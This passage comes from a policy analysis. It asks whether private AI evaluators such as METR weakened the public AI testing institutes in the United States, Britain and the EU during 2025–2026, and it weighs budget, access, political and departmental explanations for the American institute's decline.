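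It is harder to say whether AISI has since drifted. One possible sign is that in September 2026 it had no access to at least one important model before release, despite having the same mandate as before and several times CAISSI's money. But drift is a lasting decline, and AISI regained access within weeks. Transformer also found that the documents released with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported some privately, but AISI was still finding weaknesses that developers had missed.

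Two slower developments could still add up to drift. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to examine training and internal use, which AISI rarely sees. British law also has not changed, although Kyle promised in 2024 to make the testing agreements binding. Hacker counts a blocked update as part of drift, and the lack of a bill looks rather like one. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to align with the Trump administration.

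The 2025 change was a limited conversion, and AISI had probably not drifted by December 2026. Confidence in both judgements is moderate. The second would have to change if, for years, developers kept giving AISI a few weeks of access before each release while private evaluators followed the same models through training.

### A new layer in Europe

The European pattern is layering. The AI Act gave the AI Office powers that no public body had before, and it left developers' own tests and the existing national authorities in place. On paper, this strengthens the public side, because a developer can't refuse when the Commission demands access to a model.

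Private evaluators could help keep this layer strong. Developers that sign the Code of Practice normally have to bring in outside evaluators, so the Act gives evaluators work and a reason to want it enforced. German unions came to defend vocational training for a similar reason. The evaluators' interest is mixed, though, because developers choose and usually pay them.

Mahoney and Thelen expect drift when change is easy to veto and officials have wide discretion in applying the rules. Changing the AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states, so opponents of repeal have strong vetoes, and the Commission can decide for itself when to test a model. The AI Office could therefore read developers' reports year after year, hardly ever test anything, and still keep all its powers on paper. Its shortage of testers makes this more likely.

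The Act almost certainly added a layer. Confidence that this layer will strengthen public evaluation in practice is low, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. The number of models the Office tests, either itself or through experts it appoints, will be a better guide than the number of reports it receives.

### Looking for the private market's part

If private evaluators weakened a public institute, they should have left traces along one of the four routes described earlier.

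| Possible trace | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers leave for private evaluators | Some staff have left, but to unknown employers | No prominent case |
| Developers move tests to a private evaluator | No known case; OpenAI lobbied for CAISSI | None of the reported explanations for the missed tests mentions one |
| Officials cite private audits when they refuse money | No known case | No known case, and the government added £120 million |
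| The institute stops testing or loses skill | It still tests, but publishes too little for outsiders to judge its skill | It still tests and publishes |

The American documents and press reports contain other explanations. According to Transformer's account of the budget debate in June, a procedural rule limits how much money a House bill can authorise for an agency. The limit for CAISSI was $20 million. The science committee's bill authorised the full amount, and by this account the rule kept lawmakers from going further.

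OpenAI's lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the idea that developers wanted to replace CAISI with a friendlier private tester. The company talked to officials about preserving the institute's power, according to Hindustan Times, and publicly asked for it to have more resources. It may have acted out of self-interest, since analysts in the same report said that companies might fear delays if security officials took over the testing. In that case, OpenAI would have been choosing between two parts of the government, and private evaluators would have had little to do with its choice.

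The dates also count against the private market as the cause. CAISSI changed purpose in 2025 and had lost two directors and its public reports by the end of July 2026. METR announced its $71 million in August and got its place inside Anthropic in October. METR's founders were testing models before either institute opened, so officials could have had private evaluation in mind in 2025. But the large growth in its money and access came after most of the damage to CAISSI.

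The influence may even have run the other way, with donors to METR giving more because they saw CAISSI struggling, much as the shortage of public testers in Brussels attracted charitable money. By contrast, the Hyperdimensional essay argued that a well-funded institute could release tools and guidelines from which a whole field of private evaluators would grow.

The British case also suggests that a strong private field is not enough to weaken a public institute. AISI and CAISI test many of the same companies' models, and Britain has its own private evaluators, including Apollo Research and Faculty, which both began in London. Yet AISI received more money. Two countries are a small sample, and CAISI may face more competition for staff from private evaluators than AISI does. Still, an explanation of CAISI's decline has to include something that Britain lacked.

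The change of administration explains much of what happened to the American institute in 2025. The new administration distrusted what its predecessor had called AI safety and gave the institute a new name and new priorities. Party politics does not explain everything, however. A Democrat co-signed the request to study Chinese models, and Burns lost his job because of a dispute with one company.

Officials cited national security as the reason for much of what happened in 2026. That alone doesn't explain why the reports stopped, because Britain's institute works closely with the intelligence services and still publishes. Rivalry between departments is part of the explanation. Cairncross belongs to the White House and CAISSI to the Commerce Department, and the sources in the Journal's report describe a contest over who would control testing. The omission from Gold Eagle and the plan to move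 CAISSI's leaders are consistent with that rivalry. Much of this account relies on anonymous officials, some of whom were involved in the dispute.

Security worries and departmental rivalry together explain most of the events of 2026, and private evaluators explain few if any. We can therefore be fairly confident that private evaluation was not a main cause of CAISI's decline. AISI's only decline was its loss of access in September, which another government probably caused. In Europe, private evaluators have played no visible part in weakening the AI Office.

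### A decline that is easier to tolerate

Even if private evaluators did little to cause CAISSI's troubles, they may have made it easier for politicians to leave those troubles unresolved. When METR and its colleagues published their account of the Hugging Face attack in August, the public learned a great deal about the incident even though CAISSI said nothing. If nobody outside OpenAI had been able to investigate, Congress might have demanded a public investigator.

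Officials can also point to private auditors when someone asks who is checking the models. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are encouraged to hire outside evaluators. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. NDTV pointed out that this body would write standards and test models, which was already CAISI's job.

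The administration's statements support the claim only partly. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards, as they would under the White House Accord. He added that officials should keep the ability to verify compliance and enforce it. He said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government would not simply take the companies' word for it. Verifying compliance would require public staff who can check an audit, and CAISSI is the obvious place to find them.

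Others have not accepted the decline. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, before the Accord. In November, after it, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write AI bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

New York went further that month and launched its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Governor Kathy Hochul said that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word", as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported. The programme can't yet replace CAISSI's work, because its scientists can study only what companies make public. But it adds public testing capacity, and it appeared in the same autumn as the embedded evaluators.

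The weaker claim is plausible for the United States, though confidence in it is low. It would gain support if members of Congress who had asked for CAISSI's reports stopped pursuing them because the companies now had outside auditors, or if the administration cited those auditors when it next set CAISSI's budget.
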